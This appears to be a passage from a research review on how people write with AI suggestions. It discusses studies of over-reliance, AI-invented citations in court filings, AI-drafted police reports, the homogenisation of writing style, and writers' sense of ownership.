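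Comparing people who see AI suggestions with people who work without them can change the conclusion about whether the suggestions cause errors. In an experiment outside writing, reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered difficult questions after seeing a model's two most likely answers. When the model was wrong, 61% adopted its suggestion. On those same questions, people who answered without help scored 5.3 percentage points lower than the group with suggestions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many people who followed the bad suggestion would presumably have got the question wrong by themselves.

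Comparison with an unaided group can also show that AI help did harm. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) recounts an experiment in which researchers deliberately gave management consultants a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants with access to the model finished faster than an unaided group but were wrong more often. Galletta's experiment is old but just as valuable, because the results of the students without the checker show what the others could have found.

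Studies of writing with AI should also include a group that writes unaided, and count every error in both groups' finished texts, whatever its source. People who write letters alone make typos and get dates wrong. A drafting tool could introduce one error that the writer misses but prevent three that the writer would have made, and a study that counted only the errors researchers had planted in the suggestions would record that as a failure.

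Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, tabulate 18 studies of how people deal with AI advice, most of which include wrong answers. Nearly all measure whether people relied on the advice, but few measure whether people doubted it or tried to check it. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that research has not yet shown whether AI advisors make people less careful than they are with a web search or their usual sources. Studies that plant errors in AI text show that people often miss them, but provide much weaker evidence that complacency is the reason.

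### Does better AI make people check less?

If a good record makes people complacent, they might check a better model's work less, and conceivably get worse results. Dell'Acqua tested this idea on 181 professional recruiters in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an international survey that tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers.

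Some recruiters worked alone, while others got recommendations that were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. The imperfect recommendations came from prediction algorithms that software engineers had written for an earlier study, and no language model was involved. Recruiters knew how accurate their recommendations were, received feedback on the first twelve applications, and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

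Recruiters with the 85% algorithm spent less time on each application than those with the 75% algorithm, and followed the recommendations more often. They were also less accurate, but that difference was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence. The difference in the number of correct decisions could have been due to chance. Both groups did better than recruiters who had no AI, and those with perfect recommendations did best. The experiment is good evidence that people put in less effort when they know the AI is better, but much weaker evidence that better AI leads to worse decisions.

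Dell'Acqua's mathematical model explains why both could happen. The machine gives each candidate a score s between 0 and 1. If half the candidates are good, the chance that a candidate with that score is good is

P = s^(a−1) / (s^(a−1) + (1−s)^(a−1))

where a is the machine's precision. At a = 1 the score is worthless. Checking costs C, measured against a value of 1 for a correct decision, and the recruiter checks only when P lies between C and 1 − C. The model assumes that a check always reveals the truth.

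Suppose C is 0.2. With a worthless machine, the recruiter checks everybody and makes no mistakes. At a = 2, the machine alone would be right 75% of the time. The recruiter trusts scores below 0.2 or above 0.8 without checking, and gets 4% of all decisions wrong. At a = 5, the machine alone would be right 97% of the time, and the recruiter's errors fall to about 1.2%. So errors first rise as the machine improves, and then fall. The rise depends heavily on the assumption that people make no mistakes when they try. The real recruiters did make mistakes, since those who worked alone were the least accurate.

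*Counting the Bandages* uses a different theoretical argument to predict that better models may leave about as many errors in the final text. Suppose that every ten seconds of checking catches half of the remaining errors, and that a writer stops once the error rate is down to 1% because more checking wouldn't be worth the time. The writer checks for thirty seconds if the model gets 8% of details wrong, but only ten seconds if it gets 2% wrong. The better model saves the writer twenty seconds, but the reader gets a text with the same error rate. The reader benefits only when the model's own error rate drops below 1%, at which point the writer no longer checks.

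That writer isn't complacent and knows the exact error rate, which real writers have to guess. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) also notes that human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare targets, so in the checking rule, d may fall along with p. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites earlier research in which people who had seen an automated aid make a mistake checked its advice more. When a model rarely errs, writers get few such reminders to check.

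People therefore probably check text from better models less, and some of that is sensible. It is still unclear whether more errors get through. A direct test for writing would be to plant the same errors in drafts whose accuracy otherwise varies, and to record how long people spend checking them.

### Invented cases in court

Court filings provide something like an accidental seeded-error test. A chatbot makes up a case, a lawyer or litigant puts it in a filing, and the other side or the judge looks it up. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis at HEC Paris and Sciences Po, began collecting the resulting decisions in April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had found 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

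The most famous case of AI-invented citations is *Mata v. Avianca*, from New York in 2023. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, lawyers for a man suing the airline used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the man's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and found that they had acted in bad faith, partly through "acts of conscious avoidance".

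Complacency is only one possible reason that lawyers file a brief without opening the cases it cites. They may trust the software too much, but they may also be in a hurry or not know that a chatbot can invent a case. If they suspect a problem and choose not to look, that is "conscious avoidance."

Other cases are just as hard to classify. In 2026, a British crown prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent in the High Court. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the Guardian, which understood that the precedent came from an AI response during a web search. Someone who mistakes an AI answer for an ordinary search result hasn't decided to trust AI. A Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, comes closer to complacency in writing. Counsel admitted using AI to revise a brief without verifying its citations. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the corrected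 version removed the quotation marks from the invented quotations but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Even here, the admission establishes that nobody checked the citations but doesn't explain why.

In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), 64% of the entries involve people or companies representing themselves and 18% involve lawyers. Self-represented litigants may not know how to look up a case, so their errors often come as much from being unable to check as from carelessness. Lee, a barrister, warns that the figures don't establish which group errs more often, and that an entry in his collection doesn't prove anyone used AI.

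The larger problem is that nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents people have filed. The 2,334 bad ones would be 2.3% of 100,000 filings, but only 0.02% of ten million. The real total is probably large and growing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." However, his count leaves out every error that nobody caught. Invented cases are unusually easy to catch, but a judge may never notice that a brief subtly misdescribes a real one.

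The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and he is probably right, since use of AI has, if anything, risen. But the number would also fall if lawyers were more careful or if judges stopped writing about fake citations, so it is weak evidence of whether people check more or less than they did in 2023.

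### Police reports without first drafts

The number of errors that police officers miss in AI-drafted reports is unknown. Draft One, a product of the American company Axon, uses a variant of ChatGPT to turn the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report. Axon states that officers must review the report, fill in the blanks and sign off on its accuracy. The digital rights group EFF (2025) found that the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida was able to identify more than 3,000 such reports from December 2024 to March 2025. But Draft One didn't keep the original drafts, so once an officer had pasted the text into the report and closed the window, nobody could check what the officer had corrected.

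The signature isn't much help, because an officer can sign a report without reading it. EFF also reports that a bug let officers get around the safeguards against submitting unread reports on at least three occasions. Those safeguards matter more where officers can use the tool for serious cases. Fortune (2024) reported that Oklahoma City didn't use it for arrests, felonies or violent crimes, while officers in Lafayette, Indiana, could use it for any case. Skipping a check is a reasonable risk in a report on a lost bicycle, but in a report on an assault it could help send someone to prison.

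According to the Denver newspaper Westword (2025), Axon offers an option that inserts a seeded error, a nonsensical sentence that the officer must find and delete before filing the report. This can catch an officer who hasn't read the draft at all, but it is a much easier test than the one Biro's doctors faced, because nonsense is easier to notice than a plausible false statement about who threatened whom. The ACLU (2024), a civil liberties group, warns that garbled audio can add transcription errors to whatever the language model makes up. To catch those errors, the officer has to compare the draft with the recording or with a memory of the event, which isn't necessary for finding the nonsensical sentence.

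## Does relying on suggestions make the writing worse?

Writing can be worse in quality, accuracy, variety or fidelity (how well it says what the writer meant). A complaint letter can be well organised but give the wrong date for the fault, read like hundreds of others the company received that week, and ask for a refund when the writer wanted a repair. A reader can grade the letter's quality without knowing whether it is accurate, but judging variety requires comparing many people's letters. Fidelity is the hardest to judge because usually only the writer knows what they meant.

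Researchers have mostly measured graded quality, which often rises when people use AI. Higher grades are weak evidence about other outcomes, such as accuracy. People often miss errors in AI text, and a grader who doesn't check facts will miss them too.

### Better grades, less ownership

*Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues, 2024) compared short suggestions with long ones. The 131 participants, recruited through the health system of a large American university, each wrote three argumentative essays of at least 250 words. They wrote one essay without help. For another, pressing tab brought up to five possible next sentences from GPT-3, and for the remaining one, up to five possible next paragraphs. Participants wrote on video calls with their screens shared, so that nobody could secretly use ChatGPT.

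Two raters scored the essays from 1 to 7 on how well they answered the question, how concise they were, and how well they argued. Essays written without suggestions scored about 3.9. Sentence suggestions lowered the score by 0.29, and paragraph suggestions raised it by 0.18. Both changes are small but statistically significant. Paragraph suggestions also made people about a sixth faster, while sentence suggestions made no significant difference to speed. Neither type of suggestion changed how demanding people found the work.

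Writers' sense of ownership fell most with paragraph suggestions, the condition in which quality rose. On a scale from 1 to 20, people rated their ownership of the essays they wrote alone at about 19. Sentence suggestions lowered this rating by 3.65 points. Paragraph suggestions lowered it by 5.65, to an average of nearly 14, which is still well above the middle of the scale. Satisfaction with the essay, rated on the same scale, fell by 2.14 points with sentence suggestions and 1.89 with paragraph suggestions.

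Dhillon and colleagues suspect that single-sentence suggestions interrupted the writers' thinking, while paragraphs gave them a structure to work with. That fits what people said about inline suggestions in the social media study, although here suggestions appeared only when the writer asked for them. Practice may also explain part of the gap. The researchers varied the order of the essays, but 78 people got paragraph suggestions immediately after writing with sentence suggestions, so they had just practised with the software. The other 53 started with paragraph suggestions.

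Dhillon and colleagues also make a claim about complacency that their figures don't support. They write that regular and professional writers made around three more spelling errors with AI, perhaps because they went into "auto-pilot" mode. In the regression table, however, the three extra errors are the difference between these writers and people who seldom write, when none of them had AI. AI had no significant effect on any group's spelling. The software also counted an average of about 30 errors per essay, so it was probably including many words that weren't misspelt.

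Grades rose further with a better model and more ordinary tasks. Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment from early 2023 in which 453 college-educated professionals did two writing tasks typical of their jobs, such as press releases and delicate emails. Half could use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for the second task. They finished it in about 16 minutes, compared with 27 for the others. Graders from the same occupations, who didn't know which texts involved AI, scored the ChatGPT group's work 18% higher.

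Most of them did little work for those grades. A third said they had submitted ChatGPT's first answer unedited, and about half said they had edited it. Those who edited were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in the text, and their changes were mostly superficial. People who spent longer didn't get better grades, and on average, ChatGPT users scored no higher than ChatGPT's unedited output.

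Pasting was not necessarily a sign of complacency, because participants earned bonuses for good grades and it was a quick way to get them. Noy and Zhang had avoided tasks that needed precise facts, partly because checking those facts would have cost too much. An invented figure in a press release might therefore not have reduced the writer's bonus. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-3.5 could produce routine prose that professionals liked, but not that people can safely skip checking when the facts matter.

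### More alike, and more American

If many people rely on the same model, their texts may become more alike, even if each one is fine on its own. Kenneth Arnold and colleagues found an early sign of this in 2020, using predictive text much simpler than today's language models. When people wrote image captions with its suggestions, the captions were shorter and contained fewer words that the system hadn't predicted. The essays about social media also covered a narrower range of topics when people wrote them with an assistant.

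Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested which group's writing becomes more like the other's when Indians and Americans use AI suggestions. They had 60 people in India and 58 in the United States write four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. About half wrote without AI, and the rest had inline suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. Nobody had told the model to favour American culture, but the first food it suggested to the Indian writers was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

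The researchers used software to convert each text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. Texts with similar content and wording get similar numbers. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between an Indian's piece and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Pieces by people from the same country were also more alike with AI.

To see whose writing had changed, Agarwal and colleagues compared AI-assisted writing from India and the US with unaided writing from the other country. AI suggestions moved Indian writing toward unaided American writing more than they moved American writing toward unaided Indian writing, but both shifts were small. The very low p-values make these results look more certain than they are. The main comparison treats 6,960 pairs of texts as independent, although they all came from the same 118 people.

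In another test, which doesn't have that problem, the researchers trained a simple program to guess a writer's country from the embedding. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% on pieces written alone to 83.5% on those written with AI. For the leave request, which gives little occasion to mention food or festivals, it fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "India" would have been right for 55% of the people with AI, so the embedding gave the program almost no information about the writer's country. Corrections to the Indians' English don't explain the drop, because the suggestions reduced grammatical errors by similar amounts in both countries.

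The Indian writers mostly kept their own subjects when they used AI. Christmas was the favourite festival of 3 out of 24 people writing alone and 5 out of 36 writing with AI, nearly the same share. Sushi appeared in three pieces written with AI and none written without it. The descriptions changed more than the subjects did. One person writing alone about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, writing with AI, mentioned lights and sweets, family gatherings and "happiness and warmth". These are selected examples, but they show how a text can become less distinctive without becoming false.

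Different writers' work can become more alike even as each writer's vocabulary becomes more varied. Indian writers repeated words more than American writers did when working without suggestions, and suggestions removed that difference. An English teacher marking one piece at a time might well see an improvement.

How much a loss of distinctiveness matters depends on the text. A leave request rarely needs to be distinctive, and a writer who worries about sounding foreign may be glad of a standard one. The loss matters more in an account of a festival the writer celebrates, because the details that GPT-4o was unlikely to suggest are much of the reason to read it.

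### Asking only for grammar

A cautious writer might finish a draft alone and then ask an AI to revise it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested this with 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised the essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and claude-haiku, with instructions ranging from making a general revision to correcting only the grammar.

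The students had made small changes that went in many directions. The models made larger changes, and the embeddings of their revisions all moved in much the same direction. When asked for a general revision, the models cut first-person and other pronouns by 40% to 60% and used 57% to 90% more adjectives. Even when told to make minimal edits, they cut pronouns by 31% to 56%.

An embedding reflects style as well as content, so a large shift doesn't prove that the meaning changed. But the meaning did change in one of the examples. A student had argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Asked to correct only the grammar, claude-haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but still concluded that America was not ready. The revision dropped the "perhaps" and reversed the student's reason, so the argument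 no longer made sense.

The expert's comments may have encouraged some of this, since many concerned claims and evidence rather than grammar. But they can't explain all of it, because the models changed the essays' emotional language even more without the comments. The students are also an imperfect standard, since some may have changed little for lack of effort, and an essay can need a thorough rewrite. Still, someone who asks for a grammar check has good reason to expect the argument to stay the same, and so is unlikely to reread it closely. All three models are also smaller and older than the best of late 2026, which may follow such instructions better.

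Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness. They randomly chose 55 of them, who could use GPT-4o-mini as they liked. About half of the 55 used it only lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled those of people without AI. The rest had it generate much of the text. These heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people writing alone did, and the share of essays that took no side was 69% higher. They were about as satisfied with their essays as the others, whereas the people who used GPT-3 in the experiment by Dhillon and colleagues were less satisfied.

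The paper presents the neutral essays as an effect of heavy AI use. That may be right, but the researchers assigned only access to AI, and people chose how heavily to use it. Someone with no strong opinion about money has less to say, and may be more inclined both to take a neutral position and to let a chatbot write the essay. The reported loss of voice is harder to explain this way, since even an indifferent writer can tell whether a paragraph sounds like them.

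"Voice" is difficult to measure. *Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of AI revision of personal stories, treats it as variation in a set of stylistic features, but notes that literary theorists usually mean something broader that includes a writer's identity and place in society. Counting the pronouns lost in revision, for example, doesn't show whether the writer minds losing them.

The stakes can be higher in peer review than in a student essay. Abdulhai and colleagues examined 18,000 reviews of 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large AI conference. For each paper, detection software had classed one review as human-written and one as AI-written. The AI-written reviews were more than twice as likely to comment on reproducibility, and the human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a lack of clarity. The AI-written reviews also gave higher scores, by a full point according to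 the paper's abstract but by only 0.3 according to the averages it reports (4.43 and 4.13).

The reviews cover the same papers, so differences between papers can't explain the gap. Differences between reviewers might, because those who break the conference's rules by letting AI write a review may already care less about clarity. If they care about it as much as other reviewers do, the papers received criticism that reflected a model's tendencies more than the reviewers' own priorities.

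### Similar text is not proof of over-reliance

People can take a great deal from a suggestion without copying it, and Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, tried to measure how much. Forty-seven people read O. Henry's short story "After Twenty Years", in which a policeman discovers that the old friend he has arranged to meet is a wanted man. They then wrote a judgment of the friend's decision to keep the appointment and a retelling of the ending from the policeman's point of view. Each person had an AI suggestion for only one of the two tasks. The suggestion was a complete answer for the judgment and a five-point outline for the retelling. The paper doesn't name the model that wrote the suggestions.

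Two people writing about the same story will use some of the same words. To allow for this, Welzel and Vincent compared every text with the suggestion for that task, including texts by people who had never seen the suggestion. The similarity in those texts shows how much overlap to expect without any influence. If people who saw the suggestion wrote something closer to it, seeing it probably caused the extra similarity.

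They measured similarity in four ways. One was the number of distinct words the two texts shared, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The others compared grammatical structure, meaning, and sentiment (whether sentences were positive, negative or neutral). Across both tasks, seeing the suggestion raised similarity in words, structure and sentiment. Similarity in meaning also rose, from 0.642 to 0.676, but that increase could have been due to chance.

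Nearly all of the change came from the analysis, where the score for shared words rose from 0.104 to 0.128. If the suggestion and the person's answer each had 100 distinct words, they would share about 23 instead of 19. The score for matching sentiment roughly doubled, from 0.070 to 0.147. In the retelling, only sentiment changed significantly. A complete answer therefore seems to influence the writing more than an outline does, but the tasks also differed, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

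Writers' own reports differ from the similarity measures. Of the 37 who reported using the suggestion, 22 had the outline and only 15 had the complete answer, though about equal numbers had received each. Nearly everyone with the outline said they used it, but the measures barely detected this. Because someone can follow an outline point by point and share few words with it, low similarity is weak evidence that a writer worked independently.

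High similarity is also weak evidence of over-reliance, because a good suggestion may be worth copying. The professionals who pasted in ChatGPT's press releases would have scored very high on any measure of similarity, and many of them got better grades than they could have earned alone. Welzel and Vincent accept this and call what they measured *adoption*. They think adoption becomes a concern when writers don't realise how much they have adopted, when it defeats the purpose of the task, as in an exam, or when the text misrepresents what the writer thinks.

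A similarity score does not separate over-reliance on the AI from reasonable use of its suggestions. The researchers checked the suggestions for accuracy and reported no incorrect content, but the complete answer misquotes the story. It has the friend say that twenty years is "not long enough to change the shape of a man's nose", whereas in O. Henry's text it is not long enough to change a man's nose "from a Roman to a pug". Anyone who copied the false quotation after reading the story relied on the AI too much, while someone who borrowed a sensible point about loyalty may not have. The measures would count both as similarity. Counting how many people repeated the misquotation would have provided a small test of over-reliance.

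Welzel and Vincent then built an editor that shows writers how much they are adopting from AI. Four university students each wrote three paragraphs on a topic of their choice, using any AI they liked, and pasted in the AI text they consulted. As they typed, bars beside the draft showed how similar it was to that text. One student tried to lower the bars. Another saw them jump after pasting something in and thought that was fair. A student who had expected a higher score for structure was reassured, and another decided they could rely on the AI more.

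That last reaction is a useful warning for designers, because a similarity bar doesn't show where borrowing becomes excessive and writers have to decide that for themselves. Four people are too few to show whether the editor changes how anyone writes, and nobody graded the paragraphs.

### Who gains and who loses

In the experiment by Dhillon and colleagues, the small average gain from paragraph suggestions came almost entirely from people who don't write regularly. They made up about a third of the participants, and their scores rose by 0.53. Regular writers' scores rose by only 0.07 with paragraph suggestions and fell by 0.33 with sentence suggestions. Professional writers appeared to do worse with both kinds of suggestion, but there were only about seven of them, so that could easily be chance.

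Noy and Zhang saw a similar pattern. People who had done badly on the first task got much better grades with ChatGPT on the second, while those who had done well kept their grades and saved about ten minutes. A rough formula captures much of this:

G = s × (A − W) − k

Here G is the change in the grade, s is the share of the text that comes from the AI, A is the grade the AI's text would get by itself, W is the grade the writer would get alone, and k is what the text loses from fitting the pieces together. If people paste in everything, s is 1, k is 0, and the grade is the AI's, so the writer's own ability should no longer affect it. In the experiment with ChatGPT, the correlation between a person's grades on the two tasks was 0.41 for people working alone and 0.14 for those offered ChatGPT. Some correlation should remain, since a fifth of the second group chose not to use it.

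The formula also shows how suggested sentences could worsen the writing of the same people whom suggested paragraphs helped. Single sentences add less AI text and have to be fitted in more often, so k can outweigh the gain. The formula predicts that people who write better than the model will write worse when they use its text.

*Large Language Model in Creative Work* (Chen and Chan, 2024) found that experts' advertisements got fewer clicks on social media when a language model drafted them than when the experts worked without AI. The study had experts and non-experts write ads, and used clicks as the measure of quality. Some people wrote alone. Others used a language model, unnamed in the abstract, either as a "ghostwriter" that produced the draft or as a "sounding board" that commented on what the person had written. Non-experts gained nothing significant from the ghostwriter, but did better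 with the sounding board and caught up with the experts.

Chen and Chan's analysis of the texts points to *anchoring*, in which people stay too close to the first thing they see. *Harnessing Abundance* (2026), which reviews the experiment, describes the drafts as steering experts towards generic solutions. An expert starting from a blank page might reject three ordinary ideas before finding a good one, but an expert given a competent draft may only polish it. The formula doesn't include this harm, because the draft also changes what the writer contributes.

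An AI used as a sounding board adds no sentences of its own, so its benefit must come from improving the writer's own work. Getting that benefit may take a different kind of skill. Tulane University's *New Tulane study finds generative AI can boost employee creativity* (2025) describes a field experiment in which researchers randomly gave some of 250 employees at a technology consulting firm access to ChatGPT for a week. Supervisors and outside reviewers rated the ideas of those with access as more creative, but the gain depended on how well employees thought critically about their own work. The raters judged ideas rather than prose, so the results support the point only indirectly.

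Better models raise A, so fewer people should now lose marks by using AI text for routine writing. Chen and Chan's experts might do better with a model from late 2026, although they could also find a better draft harder to abandon. Higher grades won't restore variety, which may fall further if more people find the suggestions good enough to keep.

For some writers, getting the result they want matters more than sounding distinctive. Someone trying to recover a wrongly charged fee has little reason to care whether the letter sounds like everyone else's, provided that it gets the facts right and asks for the right thing. In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) analysed more than a million complaints that Americans sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from 2015 to 2024. They estimated that AI help raised the chance of a favourable outcome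 by 6.9 percentage points, using a statistical method meant to separate the effect of AI from differences between the people who used it. People who would otherwise have been less likely to succeed were more likely to use AI.

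## How much does AI help weaken the feeling that a text is one's own, and why?

People usually report feeling less ownership of what they write with AI, but the size of the drop varies widely. Ratings fell by about 70% when people typed three words and had a model write a story, and hardly at all when professionals used AI to develop their own ideas. Dhillon and colleagues found a drop of roughly 30% when AI suggested paragraphs.

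To explain that range, we need some idea of where the feeling of ownership comes from. Researchers who study AI writing usually cite a theory that predates language models and was originally about people's jobs.

### Control, close knowledge and investment

In the late 1990s, the management researchers Pierce, Dirks and Kostova proposed in *Towards a Theory of Psychological Ownership in Organizations* that employees come to feel a project, or even a whole company, is "mine" by controlling it, knowing it closely, and investing themselves in it. Employees with more say over a project should therefore feel more ownership of it. To illustrate close knowledge, the researchers borrowed the philosopher Simone Weil's example of a gardener who has worked a garden for so long that he feels it belongs to him. Investment includes time, ideas, skill and energy, and they thought its most powerful form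 was probably creating the thing oneself.

They offered these as propositions for others to test. In *The State of Psychological Ownership*, Pierce, Kostova and Dirks later applied the idea to possessions of all kinds, including immaterial ones.

The housing officer who accepts a suggested closing paragraph after reading its opening words has less control over the text, knows it less well and puts less effort into it. She decided whether to keep the paragraph but not what it would say, she doesn't know most of what it says, and her only effort was one key press. If she had read it twice, she would know it well but would still have put little into it. If she had rewritten it, she would have regained much of her control and knowledge and put in much of the missing effort.

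Complacency mainly affects how closely writers know their text, so writers who stop reading suggestions should feel less ownership. But the two social media writers who had stopped reading suggestions to the end still generally felt in control. This is compatible with the theory, because Pierce and colleagues draw on research in which control means being able to use a thing and decide how others use it. A writer keeps that kind of control over a sentence she accepts, even though she didn't choose what the assistant offered.

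Researchers can measure control, knowledge and investment separately from the feeling of ownership. *Antecedents and Consequences of Collective Psychological Ownership* describes such measures for work produced by teams, checked on samples of 210 and 140 people. Similar questions could help identify which of the three an AI writing tool reduces. The experiments below mainly measured the feeling of ownership.

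### What a score out of seven means

The questionnaires that measure ownership are short. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (Joshi and Vogel, 2024), people rated four things from 1 to 7: their personal ownership of a text, their responsibility for it, their personal connection to it and their emotional connection to it. The ownership score is the average of the four ratings.

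People answered the four questions very consistently. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of consistency, was 0.96 out of a possible 1, which implies a correlation of about 0.86 between a typical pair of questions. This suggests that the score is reliable, but it doesn't show exactly what the score measures. For example, a press officer can feel fully responsible for a statement but have no emotional connection to it, and averaging the answers would hide that difference.

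A score like this works well for comparing how a person feels about two texts, but it doesn't measure what share of a text they wrote. People who wrote every word of a story themselves gave it an average of a little over 6 out of 7, and a score of 4.6 doesn't mean that about two thirds of the story is theirs. Percentages can also mislead because the scale starts at 1. A drop from 6.29 to 4.57 is 27% of the original score but 33% of the distance to the bottom of the scale. People also use scales differently, so comparing separate groups requires more participants than comparing ratings from the same people.

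### Stories from three words, or from two hundred

Joshi and Vogel tested whether writing a longer prompt (the request a person gives a chatbot) makes the result feel more like the person's own. They recruited 41 people online in the United States and Canada and kept 31 after removing those who cheated or had technical problems. Each person produced four stories of 150 to 200 words, each about three assigned nouns such as "boy", "boat" and "cat".

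They wrote one story entirely by themselves. For the others, they wrote a prompt of three words (usually just the nouns), 50 to 100 words, or 150 to 200 words, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the story. They could submit only one prompt per story and had no opportunity to revise the result. Every finished story typed itself out on the screen, including the one the person had written, so the display itself can't explain the differences. These are the averages:

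| What the person typed | Ownership (1–7) | Effort (1–7) | Mental demand (1–7) | Similarity to finished story (0–1) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 words | 1.80 | 1.39 | 1.61 | 0.27 | 5.3 |
| 50–100 words | 3.90 | 3.39 | 2.68 | 0.43 | 3.9 |
| 150–200 words | 4.57 | 3.94 | 3.90 | 0.59 | 8.4 |
| The whole story | 6.29 | 4.35 | 4.10 | 1.00 | 9.5 |

Writers' sense of ownership rose with prompt length, but most of the gain came from the first increase in length. Going from 3 words to an average of 67 raised the ownership score by 2.1 points, while another 93 words raised it by only 0.67.

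People used the extra space mostly to tell the model what should happen in the story. Of the 62 longer prompts, 4 contained only instructions, 25 read like partly finished stories, and 33 mixed the two. One participant said, "With longer prompts, I could influence what was on display."

When people wrote alone, their ownership scores clustered near the top of the scale, with a standard deviation of 0.80. Scores varied much more with the 150-word prompts, where the standard deviation was 1.70, so someone one standard deviation above that condition's average felt about as much ownership as a typical person who had used no AI.

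In a second experiment, Joshi and Vogel tested whether still longer prompts would make people feel as much ownership as writing alone. Another 34 people wrote a story alone and wrote prompts of at least 150, 175 and 200 words, again for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ownership averaged 6.19 for the story written alone and 4.69, 4.70 and 4.54 for the three prompts. The differences among the prompts could easily be chance. Even when people typed 200 to 250 words, at least as many as the story was meant to contain, they felt about a point and a half less ownership than when they wrote the story themselves.

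The plateau at 150 words probably applies only to stories of about that length. Joshi and Vogel suspect that ownership levelled off because the model didn't use the extra detail, since longer prompts were no more similar to the resulting stories. They also gave the prompts to GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o and found no closer match. Models of late 2026 may follow a detailed prompt more faithfully, which could raise the plateau.

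### Copying an answer or working on it

Joshi and Vogel's participants had to accept whatever the model wrote, whereas people at work can usually dispute its output, edit it or start again. *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* (Tkacik, 2026) describes an experiment in *Scientific Reports* that tested how much this freedom matters. Yidan Yin of Penn State and three colleagues at the University of Southern California gave about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management writing tasks typical of their jobs. Some wrote by hand, some used AI to refine their own ideas, and some copied and pasted the AI's response. Tkacik doesn't name the model.

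Copying lowered people's sense of ownership by nearly 20% compared with writing by hand. It also lowered their confidence that they could do the task without AI and their sense that the work was meaningful, each by nearly 10%. People who collaborated with the AI gave ratings similar to those of people who wrote by hand.

Copying also increased people's enjoyment of the task and satisfaction with the result by up to 29%, so the lower ownership wasn't part of a general dislike of the experience. Everyone then did a second task by hand, and those who had copied were still less confident and found the work less meaningful. Tkacik mentions no lasting drop in ownership, which makes sense if ownership is a feeling about a particular text.

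Pasting lowered these professionals' sense of ownership by only 20%, while a three-word prompt lowered it by about 70% among Joshi and Vogel's storytellers. The study designs probably account for some of the difference. The storytellers rated all four stories, so they could compare the one they had barely contributed to with the one they had written, whereas Yin's participants rated only one text. People may also feel less attached to a routine work document to begin with, and so have less of that feeling to lose.

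The result for collaboration is encouraging but imprecise. With roughly 90 people in each group, an experiment will often miss a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, which might be half a point on a seven-point scale. Collaboration could therefore have slightly reduced the sense of ownership without the experiment detecting it. Collaboration also differs from copying in several ways at once, since people who workshop their ideas work harder, make more decisions and know the text better.

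Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Performance*, had 408 people do a task with or without AI. Using AI lowered their sense of ownership and meaning, though less so among people who were highly satisfied with their jobs. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Letting AI Do Your Work Erodes Your Confidence* describes 1,923 workers in the United States and Canada who used generative AI for workplace tasks. Those who accepted its answers with little change reported weaker ownership of their ideas than those who edited or rejected them. However, the workers chose how to use the AI, and people who were already sure of their own ideas may have been more likely to change its answers.

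### In the loop, but not in charge

People's own accounts help explain the difference between copying and collaborating. In August 2026, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked people about one recent task with AI that felt like their own work and one that didn't. Sixty-four people described at least one task. They used tools of their choice, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

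Respondents didn't feel that work was theirs when they had only approved it. "I reviewed, I looked, I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge," one wrote. They still felt ownership when they had led the work, gone back and forth with the AI, or rewritten what it produced. Bad output sometimes increased that feeling, as when the AI "failed so horribly" that it made clear to one respondent what they didn't want.

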